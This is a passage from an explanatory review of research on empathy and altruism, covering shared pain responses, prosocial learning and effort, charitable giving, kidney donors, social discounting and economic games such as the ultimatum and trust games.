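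The researchers then gave the placebo to 50 more people and gave half of them the opioid blocker naltrexone as well. The naltrexone group rated both their own pain and the other person's higher than the other half did. This suggests that felt pain and empathy for pain depend on some of the same chemistry. But a placebo works through belief, and people who expect less pain may assume that the shocks hurt others less too, even though the researchers had told them that the other person had taken nothing.

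Later results are mixed:

- Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, tested 45 people in a preregistered study. Dulling pain in one part of the body did not specifically reduce empathy for pain in that part, although they found a more general effect.
- Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, found that the placebo also changed how people experienced unpleasant touch. They still argue that part of its effect on empathy is specific to pain.
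- Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, preregistered a study of 90 people. The placebo again reduced their own pain, but it had no significant effect on their ratings of the other person's pain or of how unpleasant it was to watch. The differences were 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations, far smaller than before.

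*Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm, 2026) tested naltrexone without a placebo painkiller, to remove the role of belief. The researchers told 35 people that the pills would improve the scanner's signal, and gave each person naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in the other. They expected naltrexone to increase both felt pain and empathy, but on naltrexone people rated their own shocks as less painful (by 0.43 standard deviations) and the other person's shocks as less unpleasant to watch (by 0.36). Their ratings of how much the shocks hurt the other person did not change significantly.

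Braunstein and colleagues point out that felt pain and empathy moved in the same direction, as their theory predicts, but a drug that dulled unpleasant feelings in general would have the same effect. A fault made the brain scans unusable, so they could not check what had changed in the insula and cingulate. All the placebo studies come from this laboratory, and no other group has yet replicated them, though researchers elsewhere have reported that the painkiller acetaminophen also reduces empathy for pain.

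### People with brain damage, and people who feel no pain

Few studies have tested whether these regions are necessary for empathy for pain. In 2012 Xiaosi Gu and colleagues found that people with damage to the anterior insula were slower and less accurate at judging whether others were in pain, while people with damage to the anterior cingulate were not. The groups were small, but if the result holds up, activity in the cingulate during these tasks does not mean that people need it to recognise pain.

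People born unable to feel pain still feel distress when they look at images of bodily damage, according to *Pain suffering and the self*. Krishnan and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly pain-related parts of the anterior cingulate were active in such people. A person therefore doesn't need to have felt pain to be upset by someone else's. This also fits the idea that the shared response is to unpleasant experience in general, since these people do feel fear and sadness.

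### The same cells in rats

Electrodes can show whether the same cells respond to felt and witnessed pain. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded from rats while they watched another rat receive foot shocks. They compared the cells' responses with those to the rats' own pain, caused by a heat laser, and to fear, triggered by a tone the rats had learned to associate with shocks.

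Of the 84 cells the researchers could follow throughout, 59 responded when the rat watched another rat being shocked. Of these, 28 also responded to the laser, 14 to the tone, and only three to both. An algorithm trained on the cells' activity while a rat watched could estimate the intensity of the rat's own pain (a correlation of .66 with the true intensity). An algorithm trained on the rat's own pain failed to estimate the intensity of witnessed pain (.13), unless the researchers used only the 11 cells that clearly responded to both kinds of pain. So some cells encode both kinds of pain in the same way, but many cells that respond strongly to the animal's own pain do not. Cells of different types were also mixed together, so a scanner would blur their signals.

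The researchers then silenced this region with a drug in six rats and compared them with eight that received salt water. The treated rats froze much less when they saw another rat shocked, but just as much when they heard the tone. This suggests that the region is necessary for the reaction to another's distress, though the drug silenced all its cells, not only those that responded to both kinds of pain.

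Salience remains a possible explanation, because the laser produced a stronger response than the tone, and Carrillo and colleagues say they would need to test more kinds of emotion to rule it out. Rats also react strongly to seeing another rat shocked only if they have been shocked themselves. The researchers suggest that a rat in pain hears itself squeak and jump, and so learns to connect those sounds with pain. This is close to Heyes's account of how mirror neurons form.

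*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* argues that copying another rat's movements can't explain an observer rat's freezing, because the two animals don't freeze at the same moments. But as Carrillo and colleagues say, the result is evidence of emotional contagion and not of empathy proper, because it doesn't show that the observer knows whose pain it is.

### Does sharing pain lead to helping?

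Hartmann and colleagues also measured helping in their 2022 study. In each of 75 trials, the other person was due to receive six shocks, and the volunteer could remove one to five of them by squeezing a handle with 30% to 70% of full strength. Nobody received these shocks. The placebo group helped less often than the control group only when squeezing would remove a single shock. When they did help, they squeezed slightly less hard.

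Volunteers who found the other person's pain more unpleasant to watch helped more often. The correlation was .22, which explains about 5% of the variation in helping, and the researchers did not correct for having tested several correlations. Volunteers' ratings of how painful the shocks were for the other person did not predict helping (.01). An exploratory analysis suggested that the placebo reduced helping by making others' pain less unpleasant. However, the placebo group found others' pain about as unpleasant as the control group did, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Also, people who rate their own pain high may give high ratings to everything.

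How much people share another's pain also depends on who is suffering. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues found that brain responses to another person's pain depended on whether that person had played fairly in an earlier game. Other studies have found weaker responses to the pain of people outside one's own group.

*Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* notes that sharing another's pain can lead to either concern or personal distress. Asking people how unpleasant something is to watch doesn't show which one they feel. Unless they quit the experiment, Hartmann's volunteers could reduce their own discomfort mainly by squeezing the handle, which also reduced the other person's pain.

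## How does the brain value what happens to someone else?

Experiments with money largely avoid the problem with Hartmann's, in which helping could also relieve the helper's own discomfort. Few people feel distressed when a stranger fails to win fifty pence, so someone who works to win it for him is probably not trying to relieve her own distress. She still has to learn which actions win him money and decide whether his winnings are worth the effort.

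### Learning from surprise

According to reinforcement learning theory, people learn what pays off from prediction errors, the differences between the outcomes they get and the outcomes they expected. A learner has an estimate, V, of how rewarding an option is, and corrects it after each outcome, r:

new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

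Suppose Joel thinks a slot machine pays out half the time (V = 0.5), and it pays out (r = 1). The prediction error is 0.5. If his learning rate is 0.4 when he plays for himself and 0.2 when he plays for Nadia (both invented figures), his estimate rises to 0.70 when playing for himself and 0.60 when playing for Nadia. After another win, the estimates are 0.82 and 0.68. The wins are the same in both cases, but he is slower to learn that the machine is a good choice for Nadia.

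### Being pleased, learning and predicting

Joel may also be pleased when Nadia wins, which researchers call vicarious reward. He can feel this pleasure even if he was already certain that the machine would pay (V = 1), but the prediction error is then zero and he learns nothing from the win. If Nadia then plays for herself and picks a different machine, her choice may surprise him. That is an error in predicting what she will do, and he could make it without caring whether she wins.

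In brain scans, it is easy to mistake pleasure at someone else's win for learning from it. A win is usually both welcome and somewhat surprising, so a region that responds to any win will look as if it tracks the prediction error. To tell pleasure from learning, researchers have to show that the response shrinks as the win becomes more expected.

Errors in predicting people seem to involve different brain regions from errors in predicting money. In 2008 Timothy Behrens and colleagues scanned volunteers who chose between two options for money while another person gave them advice that was sometimes misleading. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, tracked errors in predicting the money, while activity in regions involved in thinking about other people's minds, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), tracked errors in predicting whether the adviser would be truthful.

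The review *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* describes an experiment in which participants learned partly by watching someone else play. Prediction errors about the other player's actions appeared on the outer side of the prefrontal cortex, and prediction errors about that player's winnings appeared in the vmPFC. But participants could use what they saw to improve their own play, so the vmPFC signal need not reflect any interest in the other player's welfare.

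In 2015 Matthew Apps and colleagues scanned people teaching a student which actions led to which outcomes. Activity in the teacher's anterior cingulate rose when the student's predictions were wrong, even though the teacher already knew the answers. *The Anterior Cingulate Gyrus and Social Cognition* (Apps, Rushworth and Chang, 2016) links tracking how motivated other people are to the gyrus, the part of the anterior cingulate on the surface of the fold.

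### Learning on a stranger's behalf

Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, scanned volunteers as they learned which symbols tended to bring rewards for themselves, for another person or for no one. The volunteers learned more slowly for the other person than for themselves. The scans showed activity related to prediction error, the difference between expected and actual reward that drives learning. Activity in the back part of the subgenual anterior cingulate, a small area low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked this error only when volunteers were playing for someone else. People who scored higher on empathy learned faster for others, and their subgenual response was more specific to those trials.

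In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues (2021) also found slower learning for a stranger than for oneself in 75 young adults, but not clearly in 77 older adults. The older adults learned more slowly than the young adults for themselves, but about as fast for others (Bayes factor 4.3 in favour of no difference). The young adults learned no faster for the stranger than for no one (Bayes factor 5.1), so the stranger's money affected their learning speed about as much as points with no value. The practical effect was small, since people across both age groups picked the better symbol 75% of the time for themselves and 72% for the stranger, which was not a reliable difference.

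A learning rate (α) is also an imperfect measure of how much someone cares. In the game that Cutler and colleagues used, simulated players did best with an α of about 0.55, and all the real players were below that, so faster learning helped. But a learner whose α is too high overreacts to every lucky or unlucky result. In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, young people who rated themselves higher on understanding others' feelings did better when playing for someone else (a correlation of .30) but had lower learning rates (−.26). Lockwood's group found the opposite link between empathy and learning rate.

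People may also plan ahead less when choosing for others. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) reports that people relied less on a mental map of how one choice leads to another when someone else stood to benefit. The difference was smaller in people who scored as more prosocial on another measure.

Most real choices affect both the chooser and someone else. *Neurocomputational basis of learning when choices simultaneously affect both oneself and others* (Rhoads, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that people merge the two outcomes into a single stored value for each option. But *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023) found that when volunteers weighed money for themselves against shocks to another person, a model with separate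 expectations for the money and the shocks fitted better. The difference matters when one of the outcomes changes. If an option is worth +1 for the money and −0.6 for the shock, someone who stores only the total, 0.4, will keep choosing it for a while after the money stops, but someone who stores both numbers can stop at once. People may well do either, depending on whether the two outcomes are of the same kind.

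### Cells for one's own reward and another's

Recordings from monkeys show that regions of the frontal cortex differ in how they respond to an animal's own rewards and to those of others. In *Neuronal reference frames for social decisions in primate frontal cortex*, Steve Chang and colleagues let a monkey make choices that gave juice to itself, to another monkey or to neither. Most cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responded only to the monkey's own juice. In the sulcus of the anterior cingulate, the part inside the fold, most cells fired when the monkey missed out, whether the juice went to the other monkey or to neither. In the gyrus next to it, some cells responded to the other monkey's juice, some to the monkey's own, and some to both.

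Cells that respond both when a monkey receives juice and when another monkey does are the most likely basis for vicarious reward, because they produce the same signal in either case. A cell that responds only to the other monkey's juice might just track how much that monkey gets. According to *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, amygdala cells in the same kind of task tracked the amount of juice but not who received it.

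The activity of other amygdala cells seems to predict a partner's choices. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners*, two monkeys took turns choosing between objects. Before the partner chose, some cells in the watching monkey went through a sequence of activity similar to the one other cells went through before its own choices. This fits simulation theory better than most mirror neuron evidence does, but predicting the partner's choice does not show that the watcher wants the partner to get what it chooses.

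*The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences* (Basile, Schafroth and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of whether monkeys need this region to be generous. Before surgery, the monkeys learned which pictures brought juice to themselves, to a partner or to neither. After the researchers removed the region, the monkeys still acted on the preferences they had already learned for rewarding the partner, but they did not form new ones with new pictures. They could still learn which pictures rewarded themselves, so they had not lost the ability to connect pictures with juice. In the commentary *Anterior cingulate cortex*, Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020) concluded that learning which acts help and choosing to help may be separate processes, and that only learning depends on this region.

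Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, found something similar in people. They gave the symbol game to 28 people with vmPFC damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. The people with vmPFC damage picked the better symbol for the stranger 57% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. They did better when the points went to no one, so a general difficulty with learning cannot explain the result. They also adjusted too little after good outcomes for the stranger. The damage most closely linked to this was in the subgenual cingulate, and it overlapped the spot that Lockwood's group had found in healthy volunteers. But vascular damage tends to follow the same arteries in every patient, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to one small area.

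Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) affected more than learning for others. Healthy people learned better for themselves than for no one, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

### When is helping worth the effort?

Knowing how to help someone does not make a person willing to do it. To measure willingness, researchers offer a choice between resting for a small reward and working for a larger one. In the model that best fits people's choices, effort reduces the value of the reward:

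value = reward − K × effort²

Because effort is squared, each extra step of effort reduces value more than the one before. K is how steeply effort reduces value, and each person has one K for working for themselves and another for working for someone else.

Suppose Joel can rest for 1 credit or earn 6 credits by working at effort level 4, which means squeezing a handle at half his full strength. If his K is 0.2 when he works for himself, working is worth 6 − 0.2 × 16 = 2.8, so he should work. If his K is 0.35 when he works for a stranger, working is worth 6 − 0.35 × 16 = 0.4, so he should rest. He would switch at a K of about 0.31. People don't always pick the better option, so the model also includes β, which measures how consistently they do. With a β of 1 and the usual formula for turning values into choices, Joel would work 86% of the time for himself and 35% of the time for the stranger.

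A higher K for strangers could mean that people find effort on a stranger's behalf harder, or that they value the stranger's reward less. If Joel finds the effort equally hard in both cases but values a stranger's credits at 57% of his own, his choices will also produce a K of about 0.35 (0.2 / 0.57). His choices for the stranger will look less consistent too, because the options will differ less in value.

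Young adults usually work less for others than for themselves, especially when the work is hard. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports the same gap when people clicked boxes on a screen instead of squeezing. In an imaging study described in Neuroscience News' *When Can We Be Bothered to Help Others?*, activity in the anterior cingulate gyrus represented the effort that helping would take.

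The gap between how hard people work for themselves and for others may depend on what is at stake. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (2025), people worked just as hard to reduce a stranger's pain as to reduce their own. People may care more about a stranger's pain than about the stranger's money, or they may find another person's pain unpleasant enough to want to stop it for their own sake.

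### Losing the will to help

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues gave a choice like Joel's to 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people of similar age. Bleeding on the surface of the brain had caused most of the damage, at least two years earlier. Each person first squeezed a handle as hard as possible so that the researchers could match the task to their strength. On each of 150 trials, they could rest for 1 credit or squeeze at 30% to 70% of that maximum for at least one second to earn 2 to 10 credits.

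On half the trials the credits became money for the volunteer, and on the other half they were supposed to go to a stranger. The volunteer had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving round a door. The stranger was really a member of the research team. The researchers told volunteers that the stranger would never know about the task, so volunteers had no reputation to protect and no favour to expect in return.

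The people with vmPFC damage earned about 27% fewer credits for the stranger than healthy people, and 24% fewer than the people with other damage. They earned about as many for themselves as either group, although the evidence was modest (Bayes factors of 2.1 and 3.1 in favour of no difference). Compared with the people with other damage, their K was more than twice as high for the stranger and nearly identical for themselves.

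Even when the patients chose to work for the stranger, they sometimes didn't squeeze hard enough. They reached the required force 87% of the time for the stranger and 95% for themselves, whereas healthy people managed about 97% for both. The researchers call this "superficial prosociality". The finding comes from the comparison with healthy people; the patients' force did not differ reliably from that of people with other damage.

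Some earlier lesion studies used games in which patients could keep money or give it away, so a patient who gave little might have cared less about the other person or just valued their own money more. This task required effort instead, and the patients were as willing as anyone to exert it for themselves. People with mPFC damage can still reason about what an opponent believes, so the patients probably also understood that someone else would benefit.

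It is less clear whether the damage made effort seem harder or the stranger's money seem less valuable. Healthy people accepted 92% of the easiest offers and the vmPFC group 81%, but the two groups accepted nearly the same share of the hardest offers (64% and 63%). If the damage had only made effort seem harder, the gap should have grown as the work got harder. If it had made the stranger's money seem less valuable, it should also have made choices for the stranger less consistent, but it did not measurably do so.

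The researchers then compared patients by the location of their damage, adding five with damage higher up the medial frontal lobe. Damage on the inner surface of the vmPFC, including the subgenual cingulate, was associated with working less for the stranger and more for oneself. Among the vmPFC patients alone, damage further to the side, in area 13, was associated with working relatively more for the stranger and less for oneself. A study that treated the vmPFC as one region could therefore find either more or less generosity, depending on which patients it included.

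The evidence for these maps is weaker than the evidence for the difference between the groups. Each map is based on a few dozen people at most, and the lateral patients were more prosocial only compared with other vmPFC patients. The researchers did not preregister the study, and they knew which group each person belonged to. Gueguen and colleagues recruited from the same patient database and used the same kind of session, so the two studies probably tested many of the same people.

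### The amygdala

People with amygdala damage have trouble recognising fear in others, and some researchers have inferred that the damage also makes people callous. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested willingness to empathise separately from ability by letting people choose whether to do it. On each of 40 trials, people chose between a card telling them to feel what a child in a photograph was feeling and one telling them to describe the child's appearance. The 20 people with amygdala damage included in the analysis chose to feel 43% of the time, compared with 39% for people with other brain damage and 52% for healthy people. These differences were not reliable, and neither were those in a second version, in which people chose between imagining someone else's reaction to a picture and reporting their own.

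The researchers had predicted that people with amygdala damage would choose empathy more often than the others, but this did not happen either. The groups of about 20 were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and all the patients still had one intact amygdala. Choosing to share a child's feelings is also very different from doing something for the child.

Damage to both amygdalae may have more effect than damage to one. According to *The Amygdala and Politics*, people with damage limited to the basolateral part of both amygdalae were less generous than healthy people and showed steeper social discounting, meaning that the value they placed on another person's reward fell faster as that person became more socially distant from them. But S.M., the best-known patient with damage to both amygdalae, once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger while living in poverty.

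## Why do people give to strangers, trust them and pay to punish cheats?

Gifts to strangers, like the coat S.M. gave away, puzzle economists because the giver loses something useful and may never meet the recipient again. Economists have proposed two motives, which predict different reactions to taxes. A "pure altruist" wants hungry people to eat and doesn't mind who pays, so if a tax feeds them, she may cut her own donations by the amount of the tax. Other people give for the "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself. A compulsory tax doesn't provide that satisfaction, so they should keep donating.

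### Donating in the scanner

Moll, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Human fronto-mesolimbic networks guide decisions about charitable donation*, gave 19 people $128 each and scanned them while they decided whether to support real charities. The charities' causes included abortion, the death penalty and nuclear power. In some trials, volunteers could give up $2 so that a charity would get $5; in others, they could turn down $2 to stop a charity they opposed from getting $5. People sacrificed $51 on average.

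The striatum and the ventral tegmental area, which supplies it with dopamine, were active both when people gained money and when they donated. The subgenual area, where Lockwood's group later found signals for learning to benefit a stranger, responded more to donating than to gaining money. Moll and colleagues thought the shared activity was compatible with a warm glow from giving. But every donation was voluntary, so people may have been pleased that the charity got the money.

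Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, gave 19 women $100 each and showed them a series of transfers involving their own money and a local food bank. The women could accept or reject half of the transfers, and the other half were compulsory, like a tax. When a compulsory transfer gave the food bank money, activity in the ventral striatum rose, as it did when the women gained money themselves. These responses also predicted who would give voluntarily, as the theory of pure altruism implies. Women whose reward regions responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own accepted 58% of the voluntary transfers that cost them money, compared with 31% for the others.

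There was also evidence of a warm glow. Voluntary transfers produced more activity in parts of the striatum, and the women rated them about 10% more satisfying. Some of this difference could come from being able to turn down bad deals, since the women rejected 55% of the voluntary transfers that would have cost them money. But a difference in the striatum remained when the researchers counted each rejected transfer as zero (*p* values from .01 to .04). Giving the women a choice reduced the food bank's expected income by about 10%.

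*Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, a more recent imaging study, found that the same reward regions were active during donation decisions, but only compared with rest, which is a weak test. Striatal activity may show that giving was rewarding, but it doesn't show that people gave in order to get the reward. Similarly, a father is relieved when his lost child turns up, but he didn't search in order to feel relieved.

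### Giving with and without a return

People also give because they expect something back. *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give* (Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn, 2019) pooled 36 studies with 1,150 participants. Giving counted as "altruistic" if the giver could gain only inner satisfaction, and "strategic" if it might pay off in other ways, for example if the other player could return the favour. Both kinds of giving activated overlapping reward regions more than keeping the money did. Strategic giving produced more activity in the striatum, and altruistic giving produced more in the subgenual cingulate and the back of the vmPFC. This fits the lesion studies, in which damage around the subgenual cingulate was associated with less willingness to work for a stranger.

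The pooled result is more informative than the individual studies. Two earlier experiments compared altruistic and strategic giving directly, and the regions they found did not overlap. However, Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn got usable data from fewer than half of the 80 suitable studies they identified. The strategic tasks also involved more uncertainty and more guessing about what the other player would do, so the difference may not be about motives alone. The "altruistic" category also includes people who give only for the warm glow.

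### Batson's easy escape

The social psychologist Daniel Batson asked whether anyone helps purely for the other person's sake. According to his empathy–altruism hypothesis, empathic concern produces a motive whose final goal is the other person's welfare, and any pleasure or relief the helper feels is a by-product. The rival, egoistic view is that people help for their own sake, for example to relieve personal distress.

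In 1981 Batson and colleagues set up a situation in which the two views predict different behaviour. Forty-four women watched another student, Elaine, who was really an actress on videotape, apparently receive electric shocks. When Elaine reacted badly, the experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the women could leave if they refused, while the others would have to keep watching. To vary how much concern the women felt, the researchers had told half of each group that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own.

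| What the women believed about Elaine | Offered to help when they could leave | Offered to help when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| She was like them | 91% | 82% |
| She was unlike them | 18% | 64% |

A woman who only wants to stop feeling uncomfortable should leave if she can. Most of the women who thought Elaine was unlike them did leave, but most of those who thought she was like them offered to take the shocks even though they could leave. Hartmann's volunteers had no easy way to escape the other person's pain except by helping, so their situation was similar to the one in the table's right-hand column. Each percentage in the table comes from only 11 women.

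Defenders of the egoistic view replied that leaving the room doesn't stop a person from remembering Elaine or feeling guilty. But when Eric Stocks and colleagues told some volunteers in 2009 that they would soon forget the episode, concern still led them to help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that concern makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. When volunteers believed that a drug had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping couldn't improve it, concern no longer made them more helpful. In 1989 Batson's group found that volunteers who felt concern still helped when they expected something else to cheer them up soon. Cialdini also suggested that people help those they feel at one with, which would make helping partly a favour to oneself.

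These experiments rule out selfish motives one at a time, and someone can always propose another. But the simple egoistic view that people help only to escape their own distress fits the results poorly. Batson's use of the word "empathy" can mislead. As O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019) note in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, he meant concern for the other person, although the instructions he used to produce it asked people to imagine the other's feelings.

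### People who give a kidney to a stranger

About 4,000 people in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom gave a kidney to a stranger between 2001 and 2022, according to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of vegetarian children. Donors go through medical screening, surgery and pain, and nobody pays them. The psychologist Abigail Marsh has studied them because politeness or a wish to please the experimenter cannot easily explain such a gift.

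In 2014 Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 kidney donors and 20 people who had not donated. The donors had a larger amygdala, and their right amygdala responded more strongly to fearful faces. WGBH's *The biology of altruism* (2014) reports that most of the tests found no difference between the groups. With 39 people and many comparisons, one or two differences could easily be exaggerated or due to chance. The donors were scanned after giving their kidneys, so we don't know whether the differences existed before they donated.

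Marsh's group then tested whether donors share strangers' pain more. Volunteers received painful pressure on a thumbnail and watched a stranger receive it. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* reports that responses in the anterior insula to one's own pain and to the stranger's overlapped more in 25 donors than in 27 other people. Responses to fear while waiting for the pain also overlapped more in donors.

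O'Connell and colleagues reanalysed this dataset. They trained an algorithm on each person's brain response to their own pain, then tested whether it could detect that person's response to the stranger's pain. They also tested the reverse. The algorithm worked better for donors in the right anterior insula and parts of the cingulate. After the researchers asked everyone to imagine how the stranger felt, the difference for pain disappeared, but a difference for fear remained. Donors may therefore be more inclined, but no more able, to share a stranger's pain. They did not rate the stranger's pain any higher than the other volunteers did. They also needed much stronger pressure to feel the same amount of pain (40 pounds per square inch, compared with 26), although the group differences remained after a statistical correction for this.

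Questionnaires suggest that concern matters more than shared distress. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, studied 347 people who had done something rare and costly for others, including kidney donors, aid workers and people who had risked their lives in rescues. Four of the six groups reported less personal distress in emergencies than 207 controls. Batson would expect this, because distress makes people want to get away. In a smaller study, *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that kidney donors reported more empathic concern than other people but no more empathy overall.

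### How generosity fades with distance

To measure social discounting, the fall in generosity towards people one feels less close to, researchers ask volunteers to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to a near-stranger at number 100, and to say how much money they would give up for the person at each position. The answers roughly follow a curve:

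v = V₀ / (1 + k × N)

Here v is the amount a person would give up, V₀ is the amount before any discounting, N is the position on the list, and k is how quickly generosity falls. If V₀ is $85, someone with a k of 0.06 would give up about $12 for person 100 (85 / 7), and someone with a k of 0.015 would give up $34 (85 / 2.5).

Rhoads and colleagues estimated that k was about a quarter as large in people who had given a kidney to a stranger as in controls. Rescuers and bone marrow donors did not differ reliably from controls. The commentary *Love thy stranger as thyself* (Kalenscher, 2017) describes an earlier finding that kidney donors don't feel closer to strangers than other people do, but do care more about strangers' welfare. In *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023), donors' brain activity in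 regions involved in social decisions tracked the value that the discounting formula assigned to other people's welfare.

The curve is not universal, however. *Generalizability is not optional* found that social distance had no independent effect on generosity in poor communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia, although it had the usual effect in the United States.

The donors also volunteered twice, first for surgery and then for research, so they may be unusual in ways unrelated to altruism. The controls in the six-group study were younger and more often college-educated, and the researchers could correct for these differences only statistically. Donors aren't the only people who make large sacrifices. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 65 organ donors with 119 effective altruists, members of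 a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Organ donors reported giving 10.5% of their income to charity, effective altruists 15.6% and other people 3.7%. The organ donors stood out for empathy and the effective altruists for reasoning, and both abilities predicted more impartial giving.

### Three games for strangers

Economists study fairness and trust with games played for real money.

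| Game | Rules | If everyone cares only about money |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | One player proposes how to split $10. If the other accepts, they divide it that way. If not, both get nothing. | The second player would accept $1, so the first offers $1. |
| Trust | One player has $10 and sends any part of it to another. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver returns as much as she likes. | The receiver would return nothing, so the first player keeps the $10. If he had sent it all and she had returned half, each would have $15. |
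| Public goods | Four players have 20 units each and can put any number in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. | Each unit contributed brings its owner back only 0.4, so everyone keeps their 20. If all had contributed everything, each would have 32. |

Real players are not purely selfish. When Joyce Berg and colleagues introduced the trust game in 1995, people sent an average of about $5 of their $10 and got back slightly less than they sent. In 2004 James Cox compared the trust game with a version in which the receiver couldn't return anything. People sent about $6 in the first and less than $4 in the second, so much of what looked like trust was probably generosity. Researchers have also tried to raise trust with the hormone oxytocin, but the results are disputed.

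### Why people refuse free money

In the ultimatum game, people usually refuse offers below 20% to 25% of the total. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this with inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. If a player gets x and the other gets y, the value of the outcome to the player is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

α measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and β how much she minds having more. The "max" makes the α term zero unless she has less, and the β term zero unless she has more.

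Suppose α is 0.5 and the proposer offers her $2 and keeps $8. Accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so she refuses. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she accepts. Her break-even point is $2.50, or 25% of the total, close to where many people start to refuse.

The formula also covers giving. If someone with $10 gives $1 to a person who has nothing, he loses $1 but narrows the gap between them by $2, so he gains overall if his β is above 0.5. The formula therefore predicts that people with a β above 0.5 will give until both have $5 and that people with a lower β will give nothing, but many people give something in between.

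Two other findings are harder to fit to the formula. In 2003 Armin Falk and colleagues let the proposer choose between only two splits. People refused $2 out of $10 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered $5, but only 9% of the time when the only alternative was to offer nothing. The formula predicts the same answer in both cases because the money is the same, so people must also care about the proposer's intentions, which they need theory of mind to infer.

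In the "private impunity" game, a responder who refuses an offer loses her own share, while the proposer keeps his and never learns that she refused. For the player above, refusing is worth 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4, which is much worse than accepting. Yet Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues report that people usually refuse unfair offers in this game. These refusals look more like anger or pride, since they don't reduce inequality or teach anyone a lesson.

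### The brain's response to a bad offer

In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people as they responded to offers to split $10. The participants refused offers of $1 or $2 more often when they believed a person had made them than when a computer had. Unfair offers produced more activity in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the outer side of the frontal lobes. The insula was more active when people went on to refuse an unfair offer than when they accepted one. Sanfey's group took this as a sign of a negative emotion, such as disgust. But salience could again explain the insula's response, and the unfair offers were also smaller sums.

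Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analysis on shared and distinct neural correlates of the decision-making*, pooled 24 ultimatum game studies with 692 participants and again found activity in the insula on both sides. However, 22 of the 31 comparisons were between unfair and fair offers, and only nine were between refusing and accepting. The result is therefore better evidence about noticing an unfair offer than about deciding to punish it.

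Daria Knoch and colleagues tested the dlPFC directly in 2006 with 52 male volunteers. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dlPFC in some men and the left in others, and gave the rest sham stimulation. The men with right-sided disruption accepted the lowest offers much more often, although they rated them just as unfair as the others did. When the offers came from a computer, the stimulation made no such difference. Knoch's group concluded that the right dlPFC normally helps people resist the temptation to take the money. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of brain studies, also reports more dlPFC activity in tasks where people had to override selfish impulses.

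### Paying to punish cheats

Refusing a bad offer punishes the proposer at the responder's own expense. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed how this kind of punishment can sustain cooperation. They had 240 students play the public goods game in groups of four that changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. Each player starts with 20 units, and every unit contributed pays 0.4 units to each member of the group. If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends up with 44 units and the others with 24 each. In half of the rounds, players could then pay one unit to take three from someone else. If the three contributors spend five units between them, the free rider drops to 29, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing everything.

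About 84% of the students punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. The punishers never met the same players again, so the benefits went to the free riders' next partners. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment.

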